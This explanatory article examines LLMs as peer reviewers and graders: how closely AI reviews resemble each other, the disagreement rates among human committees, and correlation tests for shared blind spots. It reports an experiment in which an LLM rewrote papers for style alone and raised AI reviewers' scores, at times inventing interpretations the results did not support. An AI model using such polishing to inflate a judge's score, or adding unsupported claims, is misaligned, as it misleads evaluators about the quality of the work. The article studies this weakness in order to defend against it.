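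On 60 papers, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human ones, with an average similarity of 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Claude, compared with 0.47 for humans. GPT-5.1 used the phrase "if not, can you comment on" in its reviews of 13% of the papers. Some of the similarity therefore comes from habitual phrasing, which is weak evidence of whether the reviewers missed the same faults. But the effect grew when the researchers looked only at weaknesses and questions, so padding doesn't explain all of it.

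In the real conference reviews, the difference was much smaller. AI-generated reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The experiment used one prompt for all its AI reviewers, while the people who submitted AI-generated reviews presumably used many.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave a language model a paper and its AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The model ran no new experiments, and each rewrite cost about $0.25. Across four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. Most changes were to style, such as adding words like "robust" and "consistent", though the model sometimes invented interpretations that the results didn't support.

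A disagreement threshold offers little protection against this, because a rewrite that raises both judges' scores equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. Claude's scores tended to rise less than those of the GPT models, so using judges from different companies could reduce the effect.

Baumann and colleagues measured only AI scores, so it isn't clear whether human reviewers would also have preferred the rewritten papers. They also didn't test essays. A school could run the same experiment cheaply by having a model polish 30 old essays without changing their content, then grading both versions with its panel. If the scores rise by more than the rubric allows for better style, students can raise their marks by having a chatbot polish their essays.

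### Human reviewers disagree too

The strongest reply to these criticisms is that human review is also unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

That is better than chance, though not by a lot. In 2014, the committees reached opposite decisions on 26% of the papers, which implies that each accepted about 26%. Two committees accepting that many papers at random would agree on 62% of them, and the real ones agreed on 74%:

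κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.32

Specialists also disagree about which criticisms matter. When two scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues rated the significance of the same criticism on a three-level scale, they agreed only 59.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the scientists' ratings almost as often, 56.7% of the time. In the Thai study, the LLM scores correlated with an examiner's at 0.63 on average, while two examiners' scores correlated with each other at 0.60.

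Authors and reviewers can also find AI reviews useful. Another conference, AAAI, provided an AI review of every main-track submission in 2026. Baumann and colleagues report that participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine measures of quality, including finding technical errors, but also found them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel because reviewers have different expertise, while models trained on similar data make similar errors. The low overlap between human reviewers' criticisms supports this. Even the worst human reviewer of each paper was right in 79% of criticisms, so most points raised by only one human were probably valid. A human panel can therefore be informative even when its members disagree a lot. When LLM judges agree closely, the later ones can add little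 to what the first one found.

### Consistency or a shared blind spot?

Correlations can help show whether LLM judges agree because they recognise quality or because they share a leaning that people don't have. If quality is the only thing that makes any two raters' scores alike, then:

correlation between an LLM and a human = √(correlation between two LLMs × correlation between two humans)

If the actual correlation between LLMs and humans is much lower than this, the LLMs probably share something else, or the humans do.

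In the Thai study, pairs of LLMs had correlations of 0.74 to 0.84, and the human average was 0.60. The formula gives about 0.69, and the actual figure was 0.63. With 15 answers, chance could easily explain the difference, so most of the LLMs' agreement could be simple consistency. Yet all three LLMs gave middling or good scores to three answers that one examiner failed, and agreement on so few answers barely affects an overall correlation.

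The conference papers look different. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. For the formula to hold, the correlation between two human scores would have to be:

0.15² / 0.49 = 0.05

Human reviewers would then be scoring almost at random, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest that they do better than that. The AI reviewers therefore probably shared a leaning. But the correlation of 0.15 comes from only 60 papers, and the true value could be as high as 0.39. In that case the human correlation would only need to be 0.31, which is believable, and the AI reviewers might share only an ability to recognise quality.

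The formula can't detect a mistake that humans and LLMs both make, and it can't show whether a particular text was misgraded. A more direct test is to plant faults in good essays, such as a statistic attributed to the wrong town, and count how many judges detect each one. If three judges each miss 30% of the faults independently, all three will miss the same fault about 3% of the time. If all three miss the same fault 20% of the time, their agreement that an essay has no such fault is weak evidence.
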